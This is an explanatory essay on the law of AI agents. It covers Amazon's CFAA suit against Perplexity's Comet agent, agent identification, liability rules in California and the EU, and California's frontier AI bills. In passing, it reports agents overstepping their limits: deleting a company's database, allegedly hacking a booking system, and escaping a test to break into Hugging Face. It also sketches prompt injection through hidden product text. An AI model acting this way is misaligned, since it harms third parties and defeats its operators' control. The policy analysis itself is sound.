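Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California statute. Both are criminal laws that also let victims sue. Under the part of the CFAA at issue, Amazon had to show that Perplexity:

- intentionally accessed a computer
- did so without authorisation, or went beyond its authorisation
- obtained information by doing so
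- obtained it from a "protected computer", which in practice includes almost any computer connected to the internet
- caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Comet's users had agreed to let the Assistant into their Amazon accounts, but Amazon had told Perplexity to keep it out. If Perplexity did access Amazon's computers, the case would depend on whether the users or Amazon could authorise that access.

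Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states. Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's social media accounts, and Facebook users had allowed it to use theirs. The court held the company liable for continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. The judges compared it to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and carries a shotgun into the bank, which can eject the visitor despite the friend's permission.

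However, *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, from the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, argues that Congress did not design the CFAA for breaches of contract. If it covered them, a customer who broke a shop's terms could be a criminal. But besides publishing terms, which Perplexity ignored, Amazon objected directly and put up a technical block, as Facebook had done.

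### The injunction and the stay

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" and sent private account information to Perplexity. Amazon easily met the $5,000 test because its employees had spent many hours detecting and blocking the agent.

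Chesney also found that Amazon would suffer irreparable harm because Perplexity would otherwise keep accessing its protected systems. Perplexity argued that it would lose its lead in AI shopping tools, but she answered that Comet could still work on other websites, as Courthouse News reported. Her order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and required the company to destroy the data they had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

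The order never affected customers. Chesney delayed it for a week, and the Ninth Circuit paused it on the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* reported that on 30 March the appeals court put the order on hold until the end of the appeal.

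### Why the Ninth Circuit disagreed

A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that Chesney had erred at the first step of the analysis, "access". Under the CFAA, accessing a computer means entering it, and the statute punishes a person or company that does so. The Assistant is not a person or company, so the judges treated it as a tool and asked who was using it to enter Amazon's computers. On the evidence before them, it was the customer. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves mean that Perplexity had entered Amazon's servers.

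The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access were a crime, a customer who asked it to buy something might be guilty of helping, and the judges thought it unlikely that Congress intended that.

*Power Ventures* remains good law. Smith distinguished it because that court had assumed there was access, without discussing the point, and focused on authorisation. It is therefore still an open question whether a customer's permission is enough for an agent, and *Power Ventures* favours the website.

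The panel's reasoning is weaker on the California statute, which also covers anyone who "causes" a computer to be accessed without permission. When Perplexity's servers send the Assistant a command to open the next page, the browser requests that page from Amazon. That looks much like causing access, even if the customer chose the goal. Smith accepted that California's definition might be broader but addressed it in only one paragraph, again concluding that the customer was the one using the tool.

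The ruling also depends heavily on how Perplexity built its product. Many agents run a browser on the developer's servers, which contact the website directly. Such a developer could not rely on the main fact that helped Perplexity, even if its agent bought the same kettle for the same customer. Smith limited the decision to the evidence in this case and left open whether Perplexity might exercise enough control on different facts.

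Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling the agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

The lawsuit continues in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that didn't match what its own servers did. If Amazon can prove that the servers did more than the judges believed, it may have the different facts that Smith allowed for. Constantin also reports that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law.

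### Security and the right to exclude

Amazon argues that it cannot protect customers from an agent it cannot detect. Kaba cited reports that attackers could trick Comet into stealing data or visiting a fake banking site. The Ninth Circuit found this evidence weak. Only one of the Amazon expert's examples involved a shopping website, and it was not Amazon's. Perplexity argued that the expert had said he could not fully reproduce the risks, and that it had addressed any that existed.

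The general risk is still real. A shopping agent reads product pages and reviews written by strangers, can see a customer's account, and can place orders. Unless the customer approves each purchase, the agent combines all three things that the Spanish data protection authority warns against combining in its "rule of 2". For example, a seller could hide text in a product description that tells agents to order ten of the item.

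But that risk does not justify keeping out every agent. If Amazon knew that an agent was shopping, it could ask the customer to confirm the order, or stop the agent from changing the delivery address. Security is a much stronger reason to require agents to identify themselves than to let Amazon ban them.

Some of Amazon's other complaints are commercial. In its letter, Amazon objects that Comet might not choose the best price or add an item to an existing delivery, and might skip Amazon's recommendations. The Ninth Circuit considered this harm rather abstract, partly because customers who choose to use an agent may not blame Amazon for the agent's choices. A shop can still have good reasons to control how it sells things, but it is harder to see why it should need an anti-hacking law to do so.

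### The right to choose a tool

Perplexity compares the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. It argues that if Amazon cannot stop people from using Safari, it should not be able to stop them from using Comet.

The comparison with Safari leaves out the most important difference, which is that Comet's Assistant can choose products. It decides what to click with help from Perplexity's servers, possibly while the customer is doing something else. Amazon therefore has a fair point that Perplexity takes part in the shopping. But the customer chose the agent and gave it the task, and the agent uses the customer's account.

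Perplexity's argument about competition is stronger. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, and that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wants to promote its own tools and "bombard" users with ads. Whatever Amazon's motives, a large retailer that could make it a federal crime to defy its refusal would have a powerful way to keep out rival agents. Other platforms could use the same power against journalists and researchers, who, the Knight First Amendment Institute points out, study platforms with automated tools, often through accounts that volunteers share with them. Platforms would have an obvious reason to block those tools.

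None of this justifies letting an agent hide that it is an agent. Customers could choose Comet just as freely if it disclosed to Amazon when the Assistant was active. Perplexity's practical difficulty is that Amazon could then block the Assistant.

That fear looks reasonable after September, when Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because they go into secure storage. Both accounts could be true, since Meta could store a password without showing it to the model. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

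Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part. But a delivery app comes between the restaurant and its customers, whereas Comet works inside an account the customer already has with Amazon. That makes Comet closer to an assistant who does someone's shopping with their loyalty card.

### A duty for agents to identify themselves

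The Ninth Circuit did not create a duty for agents to identify themselves, but it noted that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. Those terms already require agents to be transparent. For now, the duty comes from a contract, and its reach is uncertain. Customers have agreed to Amazon's terms, but an agent's developer may argue that it has not. Amazon might answer that by hiding its agent, the developer causes customers to break their agreements, and the panel left such claims open. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act does not create this duty either, because it requires disclosure to people, not to websites.

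There are three main ways for an agent to identify itself:

| Method | What the developer does | What the customer or deployer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label in the user-agent string | Adds text stating that an agent is active | Leaves the label switched on | Anyone can fake the label or leave it out |
| Signed requests | Signs the agent's requests with a secret key and publishes a matching public key | Chooses an agent that does this | Proves who runs the agent, not what the customer authorised |
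| Delegated access | Connects through a system the website provides and asks for limited permissions | Approves the permissions and can withdraw them | Works only if the website offers it |

The label is essentially what Amazon asked Perplexity for. Adding it would cost very little, but it works only if operators identify their agents honestly, since a fraudster's agent could identify itself as Chrome or Comet.

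Signatures solve the second problem, because a website can check each one against the developer's public key. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, has been working on a version called Web Bot Auth, which suits agents that run on a developer's servers. The developer of a browser like Comet, which runs on users' devices, could not safely put the same secret key in every copy, because somebody would extract it. The developer would have to give each device its own key or sign requests through its servers.

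Many other kinds of software already use delegated access, such as when someone lets a scheduling app see their calendar. A shop could use it to let an agent search and fill a basket but require the customer to confirm payment. Delegated access would protect customers best, and it would give website operators the most power, because they decide which agents may connect and what those agents can do.

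For ordinary shopping, a signature naming the agent's developer and a confirmation from the customer before payment would address most of Amazon's security concerns. But developers will have little reason to identify their agents if websites block every agent that identifies itself. A law requiring identification would work better if it also required the largest marketplaces to give a specific reason, such as fraud or a known security flaw, before blocking an agent. Small websites could reasonably keep more freedom to block agents, since their customers can easily shop elsewhere and they may not have the staff to assess each agent.

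Businesses that use shopping agents face a more immediate risk of losing their accounts. Suppose a dental clinic has an agent reorder gloves through its Amazon account, using a browser on the clinic's computer. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the clinic is the one accessing Amazon. Its access is unlikely to be hacking because it has an account, but if the agent conceals itself, the clinic may be unknowingly breaking Amazon's terms and could lose the account. If Amazon closed the account and told the clinic to stay away, sending the agent back under a new name would put the clinic at serious risk of liability under *Power Ventures*. Before buying the agent, the clinic should ask the developer whether the agent identifies itself and what it does when a website blocks it.

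## Who pays when an agent causes harm

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers much more than agents, because it defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs.

Liability indirectly obliges companies to test and supervise their agents. A company may have no statutory duty to test its agent, but if the agent hurts someone, skipped tests and ignored alerts become evidence that the company was careless. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as possibly one of the strongest incentives to prevent harm, because it gives companies a financial reason to look for risks before release.

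AB 316 creates no new right to sue, so a plaintiff must still prove negligence, a product defect or some other existing claim. The text, which FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* reproduces, also leaves defendants free to argue about:

- **Causation.** The agent may have entered the right account number, and a bank error may have sent the money elsewhere.
- **Foreseeability.** A reasonable company may have had no cause to expect this kind of harm.
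- **Comparative fault.** Someone else may share the blame, such as a customer who switched off a payment limit.

Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls the state's ban on that defense "narrow but targeted". The ban is narrow because software is not a legal person and cannot pay damages anyway. Federal officials may take a similar position. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has refused to treat agents as independent actors.

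The statute also gives courts no formula for dividing fault when agents from several developers act together. Srinivasan (2026) suggests three approaches: hold each developer liable for the whole loss, divide the loss according to fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible.

### The EU's product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products even if they were careful, a rule known as strict liability. The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, but excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

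A company is a manufacturer if it develops a product, sells it under its own name or builds it for its own use. This includes a shop that puts its brand on another firm's agent and a hospital that builds an agent for its own wards. A hospital that buys an agent and uses it as intended is not a manufacturer, though patients might still sue it under national negligence law.

The model's developer can be liable too, as the maker of a defective component. It has a defence if the fault lay in the agent's design or in the agent builder's instructions. When several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or authorised representative.

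A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for some losses:

| What a defective agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Burns someone or causes a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| Ruins a laptop that its owner uses at work and at home | Yes |
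| Deletes family photos | Yes, unless the owner can restore them for free |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No |
| Sends someone's savings to the wrong account | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Leaks private messages, or rejects an applicant because of her age | No, though other laws may apply |

These exclusions matter a lot for agents, which mostly handle money, messages and business data. Brinsa reports that in April 2026 a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS could not claim compensation for such a loss under the directive, because it is a company and the data was for professional use.

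Victims normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Because the manufacturer usually holds the evidence, a court can order it to disclose what is relevant once the victim has shown that the claim is plausible. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage
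- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

If a case is still too complex for the victim to prove, it can be enough to show that a defect is likely, or that the defect likely caused the damage. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The rule on safety requirements gives the AI Act more force in court. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a provider whose agent lacked logging might have to prove that the agent was not defective.

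A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. This defence looks weak for an agent that behaves strangely, because the preamble states that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour. A manufacturer also cannot reduce what it owes by blaming an attacker who exploited the defect.

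### Which countries are ready

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It applies to products that first reach the market on or after that date. An agent already on sale stays under the 1985 rules unless a later update changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into national law, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Twelve other countries had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's new rules take effect on 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Victims in countries that are late may have to rely on existing law for a while. Even where the new rules are in place, they cover only new products, so court decisions clarifying them will take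 some time, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026).

Some differences will remain. Finland will not let manufacturers rely on the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Reed Smith also notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals may make it easier for victims to benefit from the presumptions in complex cases, although the directive does not expressly allow this.

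In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a second law it had proposed in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with other kinds of loss. The directive dealt with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. In countries such as France, where fault claims can cover purely financial loss, those rules could have helped someone whose savings had disappeared. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* describes what remains as a dual framework of the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive.

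### Contracts and terms of service

Agents also cause losses by making bad deals. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid solely because an "electronic agent" made it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act defines electronic agents as automated means that act without a person reviewing each action at the time. Baker McKenzie reads this definition as broad enough to include modern AI agents.

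Suppose a dental clinic's agent orders 400 boxes of gloves instead of 40. The clinic cannot cancel merely because nobody checked the order, but the E-SIGN Act does not settle whether the order counts as the clinic's. A court might consider what the clinic authorised and what it led the supplier to believe. If the clinic had limited the agent to 50 boxes without telling the supplier, the supplier would have a good argument that it could not have known about the limit.

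Companies can also be responsible for what their software tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

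The tribunal found the airline negligent for giving wrong information. Nobody had sued a model developer, and the decision does not bind other courts. Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake* therefore goes too far in treating the case as an example of a general rule that the deployer is liable and the model provider is not.

Some companies want customers to bear the losses agents cause. On 13 October 2026, the US bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would be responsible for any financial losses if they gave an agent their login details (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). The bank also blocks outside agents when it detects them using customers' credentials (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, 2026).

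A bank's warning does not change the law, but US law may often leave the loss with the customer anyway. Federal rules limit consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, but they generally exclude transfers by someone the customer gave access to, as well as wires. For wires, state law usually leaves the loss with the customer if she authorised the order or if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure.

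### A household agent in California and Germany

Suppose a company sells a household agent under its own brand for $20 a month. The agent runs on another firm's model, pays bills and controls appliances. A retired teacher asks it to pay her roofer. It acts on a forged email and wires $60,000, all her savings, to a fraudster. A month later, it raises her boiler to 75°C to heat water while electricity is cheap, and she burns her arm in the shower.

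In California, the teacher's main claim against the agent company for her lost savings would be for breach of contract. Courts there usually don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses that arise from a contract. If the terms of service cap the company's liability at a year's fees, she could recover at most $240 of her $60,000. AB 316 would stop the company from blaming the agent's autonomy, but it would not affect the cap. To recover more, she would have to persuade a court that the cap was unfair, or that the company had misled her about the agent's safety. A claim against the model's developer would be even harder, because she has no contract with it.

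In California, she can sue for negligence over the burn, and AB 316 is more useful in this case. She would argue that a careful company would have set a maximum temperature that the agent could not change. She could also claim strict liability for a defective product, but US courts have not settled whether software sold on its own is a product.

The company could try to share the blame. Suppose a jury awarded $80,000 for medical bills and $120,000 for pain, and put 60% of the fault on the agent company, 25% on the boiler's maker and 15% on the model's developer. In a negligence case, she could collect the full $80,000 from any of them. For the pain, the agent company would owe $72,000, the boiler's maker $30,000 and the model's developer $18,000, so she would lose part of the $120,000 if one of them went bankrupt.

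If the teacher lived in Munich, the Product Liability Directive would not cover her lost savings, so she would again rely on her contract. German law would help her more than California's, because a company that breaks a contract must generally prove that it was not at fault. The company also cannot use its standard terms to cap what it owes for gross negligence.

In Germany, the burned teacher would not have to prove carelessness if the agent reached the market after 8 December. The agent company is a manufacturer because it sells the agent under its own name. Heating shower water to 75°C looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court could presume a defect. The teacher could claim all her compensation from the agent company, regardless of its terms of service, and the company could then seek a contribution from the others.

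### Whether the harm was foreseeable

Under AB 316, a developer cannot argue that its agent acted by itself, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The two arguments can be hard to tell apart.

Developers can reasonably argue that they should not be liable for harm they could not have foreseen. Negligence law requires people to guard against risks they could have expected, and an agent may act in a way that nobody had considered. The think tank interface notes that this unpredictability makes it difficult to show that a harm was preventable. If courts treated any strange action as foreseeable because agents sometimes act strangely, careful developers would face something close to strict liability.

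A defendant in California can be liable for harm even if it could not foresee exactly how the harm would happen. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone*, a drunk driver crashed into a roadside phone booth and injured the man inside, who sued the companies responsible for the booth. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a jury could hold the companies liable, because the test is whether they could foresee the general character of the event.

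Whether an agent's mistake was foreseeable can depend on how generally a court describes it. Axios reports that an Australian asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and that it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. "The agent does something unwanted" would cover almost any failure, while no developer would have predicted that "the agent exploits this particular flaw in this booking system." A court would probably choose a description in between, such as "the agent bypasses access controls to finish a task." After the break-ins of 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable.

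A more useful test is whether a precaution would have worked without anyone knowing in advance how the harm would happen. A $5,000 limit on transfers would have protected most of the teacher's savings from a forged email, a misread invoice or an error nobody has yet seen. A company that set no limit has a weak argument if it says the harm happened in a new way. Its argument is much stronger if the only effective precaution was to repair a flaw that nobody knew about.

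*AI Agents & Liability*, a 2024 position paper, links technical research on the properties of agents to categories of foreseeable harm and to reasonable steps developers can take against those harms. Such research makes it harder for developers to plead ignorance, but foreseeability alone does not prove negligence. A developer that foresaw a risk and took reasonable precautions should still defeat a negligence claim.

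Developers might test less, because a bad result shows that they knew about the risk. This would be a poor strategy, since courts also consider what a reasonable company would have discovered, and skipping an ordinary test can itself be negligent.

### Four ways to allocate the cost

Negligence and strict liability often lead to the same precautions but differ in who pays for the harm those precautions don't prevent. Suppose the household agent has 10,000 customers and causes five burns a year, each costing $60,000, or $300,000 in total. A fixed temperature limit would prevent them all for $50,000 a year. Under a formula that the US judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, omitting a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The company would therefore add the limit under either rule.

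If the limit cost $400,000, the company would leave it out under either rule. Under strict liability it would then pay the injured customers $300,000 a year, while under negligence the customers would bear that loss themselves.

**Negligence** is hard for victims to prove because they must show what a careful company would have done, and few practices for agents are well established. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior, also a law professor, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, such as a driverless car running a red light.

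Competitors' products can also show which precautions are practical. Hong reports that the German bank Scalable Capital lets customers trade through AI assistants, but customers must approve each trade, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money. Such evidence is useful for judging payment limits and approval steps, but less so for faults inside a model, which outsiders rarely understand.

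**Strict liability** makes developers pay for harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, which could discourage useful products. Calo thinks US courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose it on AI makers. The best reply is that developers can spread the cost. Lawfare argues that developers are generally best placed to prevent faults and to recover the cost of safety through their prices. In the example, a yearly cost of $300,000 shared among 10,000 customers is $30 each, which is far easier to bear than a $60,000 injury.

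That reply is convincing for physical injuries, which product liability law has covered for decades. It is weaker for financial losses, because one mistaken trade could cost more than a developer earns from thousands of customers. A cap would partly solve this problem, though a very low one would leave victims in the same position as the teacher under the $240 cap.

**Vicarious liability** makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful. If it applied to AI agents, the business using them would be liable. But it requires the employee to have done something wrong, and software owes nobody a duty of care. A court could instead ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been negligent. For example, a bookkeeper who sent a client's savings abroad because of one unverified email would clearly be negligent.

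However, vicarious liability would not help the teacher, because she was using the agent herself and so would be in the employer's position. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act may be a better model for consumer agents. According to interface, it moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car is sufficiently autonomous.

**Compulsory insurance** addresses the risk that a liable company cannot pay. A start-up with $100,000 in the bank cannot pay a $5 million judgment under any liability rule. In 2020 the European Parliament called for operators of high-risk AI to carry insurance, but the Product Liability Directive does not require it.

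Insurers would struggle if one faulty model failed for thousands of policyholders at once. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) warns that a single AI defect could cause large losses across many insured companies. Car insurers usually avoid this problem because their customers' crashes are mostly unrelated.

US law requires nuclear operators to each buy a fixed amount of insurance and share the cost of a larger accident through an industry pool. Agent developers could do the same, with higher contributions from companies whose models run more agents. Insurers would also have a reason to demand test results and payment limits before covering a start-up that has too little money to fear a lawsuit.

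## Whether the rules should be binding: California from SB 1047 to the bills of December 2026

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed binding safety duties on frontier developers, in 2024 and signed a lighter law, SB 53, in 2025. By 18 November 2026 his office had announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). On 7 December California legislators introduced several bills, some of which go further than SB 1047. The arguments have changed little since 2024, but there is now much more evidence to test them against.

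### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Companies that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model would also have counted as developers, as CIO Dive reported. A developer would have had to:

- protect the model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely, all before training began
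- assess, before release or any use beyond training and testing, whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack
- take reasonable care to prevent that harm, and not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it
- hire an outside auditor every year
- report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

The third duty is the main difference from SB 53, which makes large developers describe their precautions and follow them but does not require the precautions to be adequate. SB 1047's penalties were also larger. A first violation that caused serious harm could have cost a developer up to 10% of the computing bill for training the model (for example, $20 million on a $200 million bill), compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

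The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The analysis opens with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies warning of risks that included losing control of autonomous systems. Most of the industry opposed the bill, and eight of California's members of Congress intervened against it.

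Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. According to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025), his main objection was that a law aimed at the largest models would miss the risks from smaller developers. The criticism was fair, but it applies almost as well to SB 53, which also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue.

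Pho reports that Wiener, who wrote both bills, now calls the choice of the narrower law a mistake because it did not cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. He is right about incident reporting, because SB 1047 would have required developers to report an incident in which a model acted without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. If OpenAI's research model was large enough for the bill to apply, the company would have struggled to argue that it did not have to report the attack.

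It is less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its duty to assess a model before using it did not apply to testing, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. The bill would have required OpenAI to be able to shut the model down, but that would have been little help if the company did not know an attack was under way.

### The case against binding rules

In 2024 opponents could say that SB 1047 dealt with hypothetical harms. That objection no longer applies to loss of control, because AI companies have disclosed dozens of such incidents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). The incidents are good evidence for requiring developers to contain their models, monitor them and report failures. They are much weaker evidence that AI could cause mass casualties or improve itself faster than people can follow, so the objection still partly applies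 to the most restrictive proposals.

Rules also go out of date quickly. California set its threshold at 10^26 operations in September 2025, and 15 months later legislators are proposing to lower it to 10^25. Even that may not last. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, think training methods are already improving so fast that a new model below 10^25 operations can probably beat a larger one that is several months old. The usual remedy is to put the duty in the statute and let an agency update the numbers. Some duties hardly need updating, such as reporting a break-in within a day, which a company can do whatever kind of model caused it.

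Nobody appears to have published figures on what developers spend to comply with SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that better security for training and testing took "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The statement gives no figures, and it describes the cost of the safeguards themselves, which SB 53 did not specifically require. A law that did require them would impose a real cost on any developer that does not already have them.

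Fixed compliance costs take up a larger share of a smaller company's budget. For example, a compliance team of ten people at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, which is 3% of a $100 million research budget but 0.3% of a $1 billion one. Thresholds can spare start-ups this cost, but they do not help a company just above the threshold that competes with one ten times its size.

Developers who publish their models' weights cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Critics of SB 1047 feared that its shutdown rule would make open models impossible. The final text required a developer to shut down only the copies it controlled, which answered the objection but allowed downloaded copies to keep running. For open models, it makes more sense to require testing before release, because the developer has no control afterwards.

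The free speech objection is strongest against duties to publish opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that a duty to publish its views on catastrophic risk is similar. A duty to report confidentially that an agent broke into a server is easier to defend because the report states a fact, and so is a duty to monitor a test, because it regulates conduct. An order not to publish a model's weights would be harder to defend, since US courts have treated some computer code as speech.

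### The case for binding rules

OpenAI's customers can decide whether to trust its products, but Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. A lawsuit, the remedy usually proposed for people who are harmed, comes after the damage, cannot make up for a large loss of life, and requires the victim to know whom to sue. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible, and a smaller company might never have found out.

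Competition is another reason not to rely on developers' goodwill. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said at the launch of one of the December bills that basic safety practices exist but "companies largely are not doing them" for fear of falling behind (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). A rule that binds every competitor lets a company adopt these practices without losing ground to the others.

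Companies do sometimes slow down by choice. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model in August until it had stronger security controls. But it did so within weeks of disclosing the attack on Hugging Face, when it had unusually strong reasons to look careful. A better objection is that California cannot bind a developer with no connection to the state, so strict rules could help foreign rivals. How much this matters depends on how far the rules slow research. A limit on research could greatly reduce a company's lead, while reporting an incident barely affects it.

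Voluntary promises have also failed. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of highly capable AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and people familiar with the work told Fortune that the team never received anything close to that share. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI did not set up the continuous monitoring its safety framework called for, though the state has yet to prove it.

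These examples support making promises enforceable, which SB 53 already does for a large developer's published framework. They do not by themselves show that the state should write the promises. The argument for having the state write them is that SB 53 gives large developers an incentive to promise as little as possible.

The last argument for binding rules is that some incidents are visible only to the developer. OpenAI allegedly told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, and the public learned of only some of these cases when they happened. Opponents can point out that OpenAI, Google and Meta disclosed incidents without a law that clearly required it. But Hugging Face had already found the intruder in its own systems, so OpenAI's involvement might have become public anyway. This is the hardest of the four arguments to answer, because nobody outside a company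 can tell how many incidents it has not disclosed.

### The evidence dilemma and "trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group of experts to propose a framework for frontier models, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts. Senator Scott Wiener then rebuilt SB 53 around the group's advice to "trust, but verify", according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

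Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as an answer to the evidence dilemma, the choice between regulating too early and too late. The state trusts developers to design their own precautions because developers have most of the expertise. In exchange, developers disclose the evidence behind those precautions, and public bodies check it.

This is a sensible way to start, but SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. It requires no outside audit, and the year's most informative incidents may have fallen below its reporting thresholds. Information that should have helped resolve the dilemma reached the public mostly through company announcements, a subpoena and a lawsuit. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to prepare for recursive self-improvement, which they define as AI fully automating AI research. The approach is harder to apply there, because waiting for evidence is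 risky if the change happens within months.

The dilemma is more serious for limits on research than for reporting rules. If a reporting rule turns out to be too broad, the state can narrow it after some staff time has been lost. A badly chosen limit on research could cause a company to lose its market position, or delay useful work, before anyone corrected it. The state therefore needs less evidence to require reports than to restrict research.

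### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing its role in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

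Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said large companies such as OpenAI may already have the systems and resources to absorb the cost, while competitors may not. The request could therefore protect OpenAI's lead. It could also improve the company's image with regulators and investors after the attack.

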